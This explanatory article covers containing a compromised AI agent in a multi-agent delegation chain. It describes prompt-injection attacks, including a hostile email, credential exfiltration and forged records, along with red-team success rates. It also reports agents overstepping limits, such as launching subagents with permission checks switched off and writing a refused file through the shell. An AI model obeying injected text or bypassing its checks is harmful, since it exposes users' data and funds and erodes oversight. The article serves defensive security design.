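# Limiting the damage one compromised AI agent can do in a delegation chain

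## What is a delegation chain, and how does one compromised agent endanger the rest?

A delegation chain is the path that authority takes from a person through one or more AI agents to a tool, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. Companies now build systems in which one agent splits a job and hands the parts to others. An attacker who takes over any one of these agents may reach data and tools far from the point of entry. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything a compromised agent can reach or change before something outside it stops it. The size of the blast radius depends a good deal on the ordinary software around the model, which determines what an agent inherits from earlier work, what its credentials give it access to, how many further agents it can start and how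 fast someone can shut it off.

### From a request to a tool call

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent runs. The model reads its context, meaning all the text in front of it, and proposes an action. Other software carries out the action, and the result is added to the context for the next round. Each proposal is a structured request that names an operation, such as "send email", and fills in the details. The order of these requests isn't fixed in advance, because the model chooses each one based on its current context, which may include web pages, documents and messages from strangers.

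An orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's task, splits it and assigns the parts. A subagent receives its task and authority from another agent, and may pass work on to further subagents. The task is sent as text, and the authority usually as a credential, which is a key or token that a service accepts as proof that the holder may act. An agent's depth is the number of handovers between the orchestrator and that agent, so the orchestrator is at depth 0, its subagents are at depth 1, and any subagents they create are at depth 2.

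In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) place two more parties above the orchestrator: the user, whose request is the source of all legitimate authority in the chain, and the organisation that configures the agents and supplies their credentials. They also separate the question of who passed authority to whom from the question of where each piece of text came from. Diagrams of these systems tend to blur the two. A mailbox involves both, because an agent needs permission to read it and anyone who knows the address can put text into it.

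In an invented example, a firm uses agents to pay its suppliers. A clerk asks the invoice orchestrator to deal with the week's invoices, and the orchestrator has three subagents. The mail reader finds invoices in the inbox and needs 3 tool actions, which let it search the inbox, open a message and reply to the sender. The ledger agent compares each invoice with the firm's records and needs 5, which let it look up a supplier, look up an order, read an entry, write an entry and approve an invoice. The payment agent needs 2, one to prepare a transfer and one to release it. The firm's systems offer 60 tool actions, so the job doesn't need the other 50, such as those for payroll, personnel files and suppliers' bank details. The ledger agent also serves a separate workflow, the month-end closing of the books, which doesn't involve incoming mail.

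### How a hostile email gives an attacker control

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. Anthropic describes a typical case in the system card, or safety report, that it published with its Claude Fable 5.1 model in September 2026. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks an agent to summarise the inbox. If the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it.

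The weakness is that a model receives both instructions and data as text and has to judge which is which. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that many attacks with different names share this cause: something that should have remained content starts to control what the agent does.

In the invented firm, the hostile email looks like an invoice. Once the mail reader opens it, the attacker controls some or all of the mail reader's output, which is all "compromised agent" means here. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or broken any software, and the firm's logs show an agent making calls it has permission to make.

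### Why designers assume breach

Models resist prompt injection much better than they used to. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks from a newer Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For most models from other developers, the 15-attempt rate was between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a very similar set of attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies tested with different safeguards in place, so the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra is only a rough comparison.

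These rates describe a fixed list of attacks, and an attacker who adapts succeeds far more often. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker for coding tasks and gave a strengthened version 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded at least once in 38 of them, and in 36 when Anthropic switched on its injection detectors. Anthropic fairly calls the test highly permissive, since the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through that model. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The problem is worse in a delegation chain, because security depends on whichever model reads the hostile text, and a firm might well give a dull job like reading mail to a cheap one.

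The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If each hostile email had an independent 0.1% chance of success, a thousand of them would compromise at least one agent with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Ordinary hostile emails are probably weaker than the attacks Gray Swan selected, which would lower this figure. The attempts also aren't fully independent, because text that fools one copy of a model will tend to fool other copies, so successes should come in clusters.

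Some attacks give a model little reason to refuse. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a detector had nothing unusual to flag. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing connection or restricting access to the credentials file.

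OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This supports the premise that security engineers call "assume breach", which is that an attacker will eventually control some component. The designer then asks how much damage that component can do. Muruaga explicitly builds on this premise. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion from its own experience. It says better training has steadily lowered the chance of a failure, but the possible damage has grown because companies keep giving agents more access.

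### Four routes out of the mail reader

The mail reader needs 3 out of 60 actions to do its job. How the firm has connected its agents determines whether the attacker can do more than those 3. The compromise can spread in four ways.

**Inherited context and files.** Suppose the mail reader saves attachments and notes, including the attacker's text, in a folder that the ledger agent also uses. Days after the invoice run has finished, the ledger agent opens the folder for the month-end closing and reads the planted instructions. Anthropic warns of this pattern in memory features, project instruction files, shared workspaces and the saved state of long-running agents, because an injection in any of them loads again each time the agent starts. Jing and colleagues add that shared memory makes a clean recovery much harder than in a single-agent system. This threat is easy to leave out of a design.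 Muruaga's threat model assumes that the attacker cannot operate across sessions (a session is the context, files, processes and credentials that belong to one run of one task), but a shared folder is enough to make that assumption false.

Suppose the firm gave the orchestrator one credential that covers all 60 actions and, for convenience, all three subagents share it. The mail reader's instructions mention only invoices, but the credential lets it take any of those actions. The attacker can therefore have the mail reader change a supplier's bank details and release a transfer directly. This bypasses the ledger and payment agents, so their resistance to injection doesn't help.

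If the mail reader can start subagents, the attacker can write their instructions. These subagents may have the mail reader's authority, start with fewer checks than it has, and keep working after someone has stopped it. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with some safeguards relaxed, found cases of the model launching subagents with permission checks switched off. Together with some related behaviour, these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task and no attacker was involved, but an attacker who knew that the checks could be switched off could ask the model to do it.

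A compromised agent can do harm through messages that other agents trust. For example, the mail reader tells the orchestrator that an invoice is genuine and that the supplier has a new bank account. The orchestrator passes this on, the ledger agent approves the invoice and the payment agent pays it. Each agent has used only its own permissions. Anthropic sees the danger in trusting a subagent's output more than raw tool results because it came from inside the system. A subagent can also protect the orchestrator from untrusted text by reading it and returning only structured facts, such as an amount and a date.

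Jing and colleagues survey early experiments in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to the next. Recent evidence on how readily models obey other agents is more mixed. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board containing messages that urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, a large improvement on a test that OpenAI had repeatedly revised to provoke the behaviour. But the messages came from strangers, whom an agent has good reason to ignore. An orchestrator cannot do its job if it ignores its own mail reader, and OpenAI says that its measurements do not cover messages between agents that serve the same user in the same system.

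### The confused deputy and the enforcement point

The payment agent that pays the false invoice is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. In his story, a compiler had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which an agent uses the authority of the person at the top of the chain to follow instructions in text from a tool.

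A credential check alone does not help the deputy, because it can establish that a request comes from the payment agent but not whose purpose the payment serves. Muruaga points out that permissions can also do harm in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. The mail reader has this combination, since it can open any message in the inbox and reply to the attacker.

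Telling the model to be careful is also not enough, because an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is more text in the context, and an attacker's text may override it. The alternative is an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that checks every tool call and can refuse it. When the mail reader requests a transfer release, the enforcement point compares the request with the mail reader's 3 permitted actions and refuses it, and the hostile email cannot influence that comparison.

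A rule can still fail if it checks the wrong thing. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in which a planted file contained instructions to upload a user's documents with the attacker's account key. The outgoing filter checked only the destination, and it let the documents through because Anthropic's service was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token.

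Four limits rely on enforcement of this kind. Separate sessions give each task its own context, files, processes and credentials, so the month-end closing never opens the folder that the hostile email reached. Separate credentials allow the mail reader to perform only its 3 actions, and each further handover can narrow that authority but never widen it. Caps on fan-out (the number of subagents one agent creates) and on depth restrict how many subagents the attacker can start and how far down the chain they can go. The fourth limit is the power to cut off a single agent, so the firm can withdraw the mail reader's authority while the ledger and payment agents keep working. None of these limits checks whether the mail reader's report about the new bank account is true, so the route through trusted messages stays partly open even when all four work.

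## What can be borrowed from microservices and zero-trust networks?

The four limits mostly adapt methods that engineers used to contain failures and intruders in large computer systems long before AI agents existed. Some of these methods come from microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. A company may run hundreds of them, and a request can pass through many before it reaches a database, much as a task passes down a delegation chain. Other methods come from network security and from the operating systems of the 1970s. All of these methods rely on assumptions about the programs they restrict, and some of those assumptions don't hold for agents.

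### Bulkheads, circuit breakers and cells

A bulkhead is a wall that divides a ship's hull into watertight compartments, so that one hole doesn't sink the ship. *Release It!, 2nd Edition* (Nygard, 2018), a handbook for people who run large systems, applies the idea to software. If an application runs on four independent servers, a hardware fault in one can't spread to the other three.

Nygard's "stability patterns" also include the circuit breaker, software that sits between a service and one of its dependencies and counts failed calls. When the failures pass a threshold, the breaker opens, and every further call fails immediately without reaching the dependency. After a pause, the breaker lets a trial call through and closes again if the call succeeds. This keeps the caller from hanging while it waits for an answer and gives the dependency time to recover.

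The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds whole systems out of compartments. Its *What is a cell-based architecture?* describes an application that runs as several complete copies, or cells, which share no state. A thin router sends each request to a cell according to a key such as the customer's number, and a separate control plane creates and removes cells and moves customers between them. If ten cells handle equal shares of the traffic, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. AWS intends cells to contain faults such as a bad software update or a "poison pill", a request that breaks whatever component handles it. A hostile email is similar, but it takes over the component instead of crashing it.

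### The arithmetic of shuffle sharding

AWS developed shuffle-sharding, a refinement of ordinary sharding, for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses, because attackers often flood such services with traffic. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method with an example of eight workers, which could be servers or queues. If every worker serves every customer, one harmful customer can take down a worker, then the one that picks up its load, and eventually all eight. Ordinary sharding divides the workers into four fixed pairs, so the same customer takes down only one pair, which is a quarter of the service.

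Shuffle sharding instead assigns each customer a pair drawn from all eight workers, which gives (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If a harmful customer knocks out both of its workers, 1 of the 28 pairs has no healthy worker, 12 have one broken worker and one healthy one (2 × 6), and 15 have no broken worker. If customers are spread evenly across the pairs, only 1/28 of them, about 3.6%, lose service completely. Customers in the 12 mixed pairs keep their service as long as their software retries failed requests on the other worker. Route 53 uses 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations.

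These figures measure lost service. An attacker who takes over workers and reads the data passing through them can expose any customer who shares even one worker with the attacker. That applies to 13 of the 28 pairs, or 46% of customers, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. A firm that spread its clients over a pool of long-running agents in this way would reduce outages but make data theft worse.

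### Segmentation and zero trust

Older corporate networks had strong outer defenses but few checks inside, so an intruder who got through could move from machine to machine. Security engineers call this lateral movement. Network segmentation limits it by dividing the network into parts and placing a gateway in front of each. In micro-segmentation, a gateway may protect a single resource.

Zero trust goes further. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, assumes that an attacker is already inside. A machine isn't trusted just because it is on the company network, and access to one resource doesn't grant access to another. When a user or program asks for a resource, a policy engine decides whether to allow it, based on the requester's identity, the condition of the device and the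 firm's rules. A policy administrator carries out the decision through an enforcement point, which opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection.

Rose and colleagues call the space behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted equally and the checkpoint cannot control what happens. They recommend making the zone as small as possible by moving checks closer to each resource. In the invented firm, a single credential covers all 60 tool actions, so the whole system is one implicit trust zone. A check in front of each tool would shrink it.

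The guide acknowledges that an attacker who controls the account and computer of a human resources employee may still be able to open the employee database, because that employee is allowed to. It also warns of the confused-deputy problem in software agents, without using that name, but offers no remedy.

### Least privilege and the confinement problem

Operating-system researchers had worked out the underlying principles decades earlier. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Limiting the mail reader to 3 actions out of 60 directly applies this principle.

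Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Under a rule he calls transitivity, a confined program may call other programs only if each of them is either trusted or confined as well. For agents, this means that whatever restricts the mail reader must also restrict every subagent it starts. Lampson rejects the simpler rule of total isolation, which forbids calls to any other program, as impractical because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He also requires a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next, and the folder that links the invoice run to the month-end closing breaks that rule.

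A program can leak data through channels it needs for its work. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which could carry hidden data to the program's owner. He suggests restricting the form of the bill until it can carry only a few bits or tens of bits. The mail reader's report to the orchestrator is a similar channel, and limiting it to structured facts also narrows it. But a report in the right form can still be false. Lampson saw no general technical way to ensure that a program does its job correctly, short of certifying the program itself. The orchestrator has the same problem when the mail reader reports a new bank account.

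Caps on fan-out and depth come instead from operating-system quotas, which limit how many processes or how much memory one user can use.

| Older practice | What it does | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bulkheads and cells | Keep a failure inside one compartment | A separate session for each task, often in its own container or microVM (a small virtual machine) |
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a failing component | Cutting off one agent while the rest keep working |
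| Shuffle sharding | Gives each customer a different mix of workers | Spreading customers over a pool of long-running agents |
| Segmentation | Limits which machines can reach each other | A list of the destinations each session may contact |
| Zero trust | Checks each request close to the resource | A check on every tool call, under the subagent's own identity |
| Least privilege | Grants only what the job requires | A separate, narrower credential for each subagent |
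| Confinement | Extends a program's limits to the programs it calls | Limits that also bind every further subagent |
| Quotas | Cap the processes and memory one user can take | Caps on fan-out and depth |

### Where agents differ from services

Engineers know much less about a system of agents than about a system of microservices. They write and deploy a microservice before it handles any work, so they know which services exist, roughly which calls each one makes, and the format of every message.

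**Agents create other agents.** Zero trust expects a firm to list its users, devices and services before writing rules for them. But a subagent may exist for only two minutes, and the agent that decided to create it may be compromised. Per-request checks still work if ordinary software, not the parent agent, gives each new subagent its identity and permissions. Workload identity systems, which issue credentials to short-lived programs, already do something similar. The checks also have to cover agents further up the chain than the immediate caller. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) points out that subagents' credentials can stay valid after an attacker has compromised the agent that gave them their work.

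Current products don't hold subagents to least privilege. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside its working folder exactly when its parent could. This satisfies Lampson's transitivity rule, because the subagent doesn't escape its parent's limits, but a subagent with a small job still has all of its parent's access to files.

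An agent chooses its own next step, which makes it harder to use defences that depend on recognising normal behaviour. A circuit breaker trips when calls fail or time out, but a compromised mail-reading agent can return prompt, well-formed answers. The breaker is still useful, but it needs a different trigger. Least privilege is also harder to apply, because the designer has to allow for every step the agent might reasonably need.

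A service that gets a refusal usually reports an error, whereas an agent may look for another way to complete the task. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini CLI to write a file outside the working folder, its model did so through the shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands, in all five runs. In four of them, the file tool had refused first. No attacker was involved. An enforcement point therefore has to cover every route to a resource, which a check inside one tool doesn't do.

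The most serious difference is that agents receive data and instructions mixed together, which makes prompt injection possible. A conventional payment service accepts only an account number, an amount and a date, while an agent accepts free text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a protection in ordinary computers that marks parts of memory as data so that the processor won't run their contents as code. Language models have no reliable equivalent. Bulkheads and segments still block traffic that isn't supposed to cross them, but they have to let legitimate messages through, and any message in free text can carry an injected instruction.

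Designers can recover some of the lost protection by requiring fixed fields, or at least labels that an agent can't forge. Li and colleagues had a subagent label its report with a false sender's name. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a format that kept the label from looking real. In Codex CLI, the false label was indistinguishable from a genuine one. The experiment didn't measure whether the label changed the receiving model's behavior.

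Partitions and network filters transfer best to agent delegation chains because they work the same way whatever the model outputs. Per-request checks and least privilege also transfer, but require more design work. Circuit breakers need a new trigger, and shuffle sharding is poorly suited to stopping an attacker who wants data.

### A process to confine, or an operating system?

Pirch and colleagues think designers should treat the model as an untrusted user of a computer, and the software that runs the model as the kernel, the operating system's core, which controls access to everything else. They tried 16 attacks on four open-source assistants that run in the user's environment with access to files and accounts. OpenClaw is the best known. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation, Nanobot is a minimal version, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

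An operating system gives each process its own memory, which other processes can't read. None of the four assistants had an equivalent. Tools that run one after another share a single context, so the output of one can steer the next, and nothing reliably separates one user's data from another's. In the simplest attack, which worked on all four assistants, one user told the assistant a secret and a second user got it by asking.

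A sandbox alone isn't enough, as NemoClaw's results show. It stopped four of Pirch and colleagues' five sandboxing attacks and was the only assistant that refused to fetch an arbitrary web address. But all five attacks on process isolation succeeded, because the sandbox surrounds the whole assistant and the data the attacker wanted was already inside.

A stronger model helped OpenClaw much more than IronClaw. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122b, all 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 7 succeeded against IronClaw. With GPT-5.5, 5 succeeded against OpenClaw and 6 against IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues did little to adapt their prompts to GPT-5.5, so its counts may be too low. In this small sample, the more cautious model made up for much of OpenClaw's careless design but removed only one of IronClaw's remaining weaknesses. The tests used recommended default settings as of May 2026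 and left out coding agents, so they don't show how common the problem is in other setups.

Li and colleagues argue that a modern coding agent is already an operating system, rather than a process that one should confine, because it shares the computer's resources among several tasks, controls access to them through tool calls, and keeps state between sessions. They checked current agents for 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. Only 11 carry over intact, and 65 are missing. Most of the others exist in a weak form that depends on the model's compliance or on a check that doesn't cover every route. Existing defences, such as sandboxes and reviews of add-on software, mostly protect the agent's boundary and leave its interior open.

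The count is a rough guide because it gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. Li and colleagues also based 84 of the 116 verdicts on their own analysis of documentation and design. When they tested 25 mechanisms by experiment, 2 of the 25 verdicts changed, both from missing to weak.

Some problems have no ready-made solution to borrow. An operating system keeps a log that the programs it monitors can't alter, but an agent may be able to rewrite the record of its own actions. When Li and colleagues added a forged entry to a saved session, all three coding agents they tested loaded it as a message from the user in eight runs out of eight. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't prevent this, because the saved session is inside the sandbox.

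Both papers argue that enforcement has to sit outside the model, and they suggest much the same design for a delegation chain. A sandbox shared by the mail reader, the ledger agent and the payment agent protects the firm's computers but doesn't protect the agents from one another. Giving each agent its own session and credential creates boundaries between them that ordinary software can guard. These boundaries don't separate documents within a session, so if the mail reader opens twenty invoices in one session, a malicious invoice can still change what the agent reports about the other nineteen.

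## How is blast radius defined and measured?

The simplest measure of blast radius is the number of actions a compromised agent can carry out. In the invoice example, the mail reader can carry out 60 actions with the shared credential and 3 with a credential for its own job, a 95% reduction.

The measured blast radius depends on what counts as one action. "Open a message" is a single tool action, but it can be used on every message in an inbox of 20,000. Counting each pairing of an action with a resource would count this as 20,000 rather than one. It would also distinguish a credential for the whole inbox from one for this week's invoices, which a count of tool actions can't do.

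### Scope and budget

Muruaga defines blast radius by counting resources and accounting for how much an agent has already done. The definition starts from the agent's scope, S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it may not carry out in one session.

When an agent hands over part of its work, software outside the model combines the parent's scope with the scope that the firm has defined for the subagent's role:

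S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The subagent gets only the resources, action types and data classes that appear in both the orchestrator's scope and the scope of its own role, and it has to obey the bans from both. Suppose the orchestrator may use the inbox, the ledger and the payment service, while the firm's role for mail readers covers the inbox and the staff calendar. The mail reader gets the inbox but not the calendar, because the orchestrator can't delegate access it doesn't have.

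Scope defines what an agent may touch but not how much it may do, so a budget sets six limits for the session: chain depth, cumulative blast radius, number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and compute use. These limits can be lowered at a handover but never raised.

To keep a running total of blast radius, the firm gives each resource a score between 0 and 1. Muruaga's default formula is 0.4 × breadth + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity, where breadth reflects how many people and systems a misuse would affect. It gives these illustrative scores:

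| Resource | Breadth | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| A shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| A customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending an external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| A production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

The maximal blast radius of an agent p is then

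BR(p) = { r in R(p) : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p) }

where blast(r) is the score of resource r. The set contains every resource in the agent's scope whose score fits within the budget the agent has left. Because the formula tests each resource separately, it shows what the agent could touch next, not everything it could touch in total.

### Why the maximal blast radius cannot grow along the chain

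Muruaga proves that a subagent's maximal blast radius always lies within its parent's. The subagent's resources are a subset of the parent's, because combining two scopes can only remove resources. Its ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and it inherits the parent's spending, so it has no more budget left than the parent. Any resource that fits within the subagent's remaining budget therefore also fits within the parent's. The same argument applies at every further handover.

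The proof fails unless a subagent inherits the total its parent has already used. Suppose an orchestrator with a ceiling of 1.2 has used a calendar entry and a team document, which total 0.54. The remaining 0.66 is too little to open a customer record (0.72) or send an external email (0.78). The orchestrator then starts a subagent with the same resources in scope and a ceiling of 0.84, the default 70% of its own. If the subagent inherits the 0.54, it has 0.30 left and can reach only calendar entries. If it starts from zero, it has the full 0.84 and can open a customer record or send an external email. A compromised orchestrator could then get around its own limit by starting a subagent.

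The inherited figure also has to stay current. If the orchestrator delegates first and spends the 0.54 afterwards, the subagent's account has to rise too, or the same gap appears.

The "Blast Radius Monotonicity" theorem shows only that the blast radius doesn't grow, so it can still be large. A firm that gives every agent the same 60-action credential can satisfy the theorem at any depth. The theorem also covers only a single path down the chain. Ten subagents of the orchestrator above could each spend the remaining 0.30, for a total of 3.0, unless the firm keeps one account for the whole session.

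Muruaga tested an implementation of the model on 99 delegation chains with 2 to 8 handovers. The software correctly allowed the action in 23 chains and refused it in the other 76, for reasons such as a widened scope or an exhausted budget. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but little evidence of how much an attacker could reach in a working firm, which depends on the scopes and scores the firm has chosen.

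### Reach among 8,100 actions

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured reach by counting the actions that one compromised subagent could carry out. They generated 2,000 random attack scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource. When the subagent held a shared bearer credential, a token that works for whoever presents it, it could carry out all 8,100 actions in every scenario. The average fell to 1.5 actions when the subagent held a token valid only for its delegated task.

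Both figures follow largely from the test's design. The shared credential let its holder reach everything, while the scoped token allowed only the delegated task, and the random tasks averaged 1.5 actions. Doubling the size of the environment would double the ratio between the two figures without improving security. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the reduction depends on the environment's size. They put more weight on the fact that reach under scoped tokens stays the same as the environment grows, which is a real advantage for a firm that keeps adding tools.

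The experiment used no live model, and the scenario generator already had the set of actions each task needed. A real administrator has to guess, and one who can't predict what the mail reader will need next month will probably grant more than 3 actions. The blast radius will be the full set of actions granted.

### Severity and the choice of weights

A plain count of actions gives each one the same weight. The payment agent is the safest of the three subagents by this measure because it has only 2 actions, even though one of them releases money.

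In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) weight actions by the harm they could do. They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, and generated thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need. They then checked which of these calls various defences would allow. A reversible call counts 1 if it affects only the user, as reading a file does, and 3 if it affects someone else. An irreversible call counts 9 if it affects only the user and 27 if it affects other people or money. A defence's score is the weight of the unneeded calls it allows divided by the weight of all the unneeded calls.

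A list that permits only the tools each task needs, by name, scored 0.355, meaning it left open more than a third of the weighted harm, because a permitted tool still accepts any account, file or recipient. A list that also fixed those details, which Sharma and colleagues wrote using the correct answers, scored 0.002. Four research defences scored between 0.08 and 0.13 in their standard set-ups. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether each call may run, scored 0.30 on a slightly smaller set of calls. The mail reader's credential is a list of tool names, so cutting 60 actions to 3 reduces the possible harm by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of actions, because the attacker can still choose which message to open and what to write in the reply.

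The choice of weights can change the result. With the default weights, the defences Permission Assistant and CaMeL scored 0.081 and 0.090, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. With equal weights for all calls, Permission Assistant scored 0.207 and CaMeL 0.110, so CaMeL did clearly better. Rankings were more stable when more harmful calls kept higher weights. Researchers also disagree about how steep the scale should be. *Ajar* counts the worst calls 27 times as heavily as the mildest, while *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) rates permissions 3, 2 or 1.

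In Muruaga's model, the choice of weights can change what an agent is allowed to do. An agent with 0.75 of its budget left may open a customer record, which scores 0.72, but not send an external email, which scores 0.78. If the firm swaps the weights for irreversibility and sensitivity, the record scores 0.78 and the email 0.68, so the agent may only send the email. Muruaga recommends basing the scores on existing risk assessments, but those also rest on judgement.

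### Influence through messages

Permission counts also leave out what a compromised agent can get other agents to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes effective autonomy, a measure that adds up an agent's own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. The mail reader reports to the orchestrator, which instructs the ledger agent and the payment agent. If the orchestrator has no tools of its own, the mail reader's effective autonomy is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 actions. These include releasing a transfer, which the mail reader has no permission to do.

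The figure of 10 is a worst case. Parisel counts a link between two agents if their permissions span enough of the organisation to pass a threshold the firm chooses, and either they can exchange messages or one can write to a place that the other reads. A link means that one agent might influence the other, not that the other will follow its instructions.

How easily a compromise passes from one agent to another depends on both agents' models. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records among genuine files and had Claude Code answer questions from them. When the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, read the files itself, five forged documents misled it in 1 of 180 trials. When it had to rely on a weaker subagent, Claude Haiku 4.5, it gave the forged answer in 75 of 180. With a second copy of Opus 5 as the subagent, it never gave the forged answer. In separate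 simulations, five models that received a corrupted subagent's error repeated it in 751 of 757 trials.

These results don't establish a general rate at which one agent influences another. Some forgeries fooled a strong orchestrator even when it read the files itself, so delegation made little difference in those cases. Every system that Wang and Mannby tested with explicit planted instructions resisted them, and the successful forgeries looked like ordinary records. The mail reader's false report about a new bank account is also a forgery that looks like an ordinary record.

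An agent's blast radius also depends on its position in the network, so two agents with identical permissions can have very different blast radii. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes tests on networks of six agents, one of them an attacker. The attack succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker sat at the hub, through which all the others communicated, and 24% when it sat at the edge. When every agent could talk to every other, the rate was 33%. In *MESA* (2026), Li, Domico and colleagues corrupted individual message channels and found that 20% of them accounted for more than half of the successful attacks.

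### Spread in running systems

Some researchers run a multi-agent system and measure how far an attack or error spreads, but they define "blast radius" differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. *CARI* (2026) defines it as the share of agents that the attacker compromises. In tests with ten coding agents that all used one malicious service, the mean was between 84.7% and 98.7%, depending on the model. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) uses a five-level scale, on which level 3 means that the effect has reached the agent's container but not the computer that hosts it. Parisel defines it as the distance between two actions in a firm's organisational hierarchy, adjusted for sensitivity.

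*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) takes its measures from epidemiology. In its simulations, a document plants instructions in one assistant's memory. With help from the attacker's server, the assistant later copies them into new documents that other people's assistants read. Across 36 settings with 3 to 12 assistants each, the attacker's goal reached 98% of assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 38% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna.

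The paper also estimates how likely an attack is to survive each further step. If S(1) is the chance that it infects at least one assistant and p is the chance that it continues after each step, the chance that it gets at least h steps is

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

For GPT-5.6 Luna, S(1) was 0.80 and p was 0.71, so the formula gives the attack about a 29% chance (0.80 × 0.71³) of reaching a fourth step. The observed rate was lower, at 24%, partly because some simulations ended while the attack was still spreading. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, p was 0.98, so distance gave almost no protection. *Mind Viruses* (2026) similarly estimates the chance of infection at each step. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* worked for different people and had no direct contact, so its numbers don't apply to a delegation chain. A firm could still use the method to measure how often a planted instruction survives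 each of its own handovers.

None of these measures shows how much harm occurs before someone notices. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an error has spread by the time an alarm goes off. In one test, a planning agent gave a home assistant a corrupted schedule, and the assistant's memory carried the error from task to task. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then the error had typically affected 15 of 81 tasks and caused 7 wrong commands to a lamp. If nobody intervened, another 13 wrong commands followed, the first 7.6 seconds after the alarm. In seven other workflows, the error had typically affected 5 tasks by the time of a late alarm, or 48% of those it would eventually reach. The agents' permissions were the same whether the alarm came early or late, so counting permissions would not have shown the difference.

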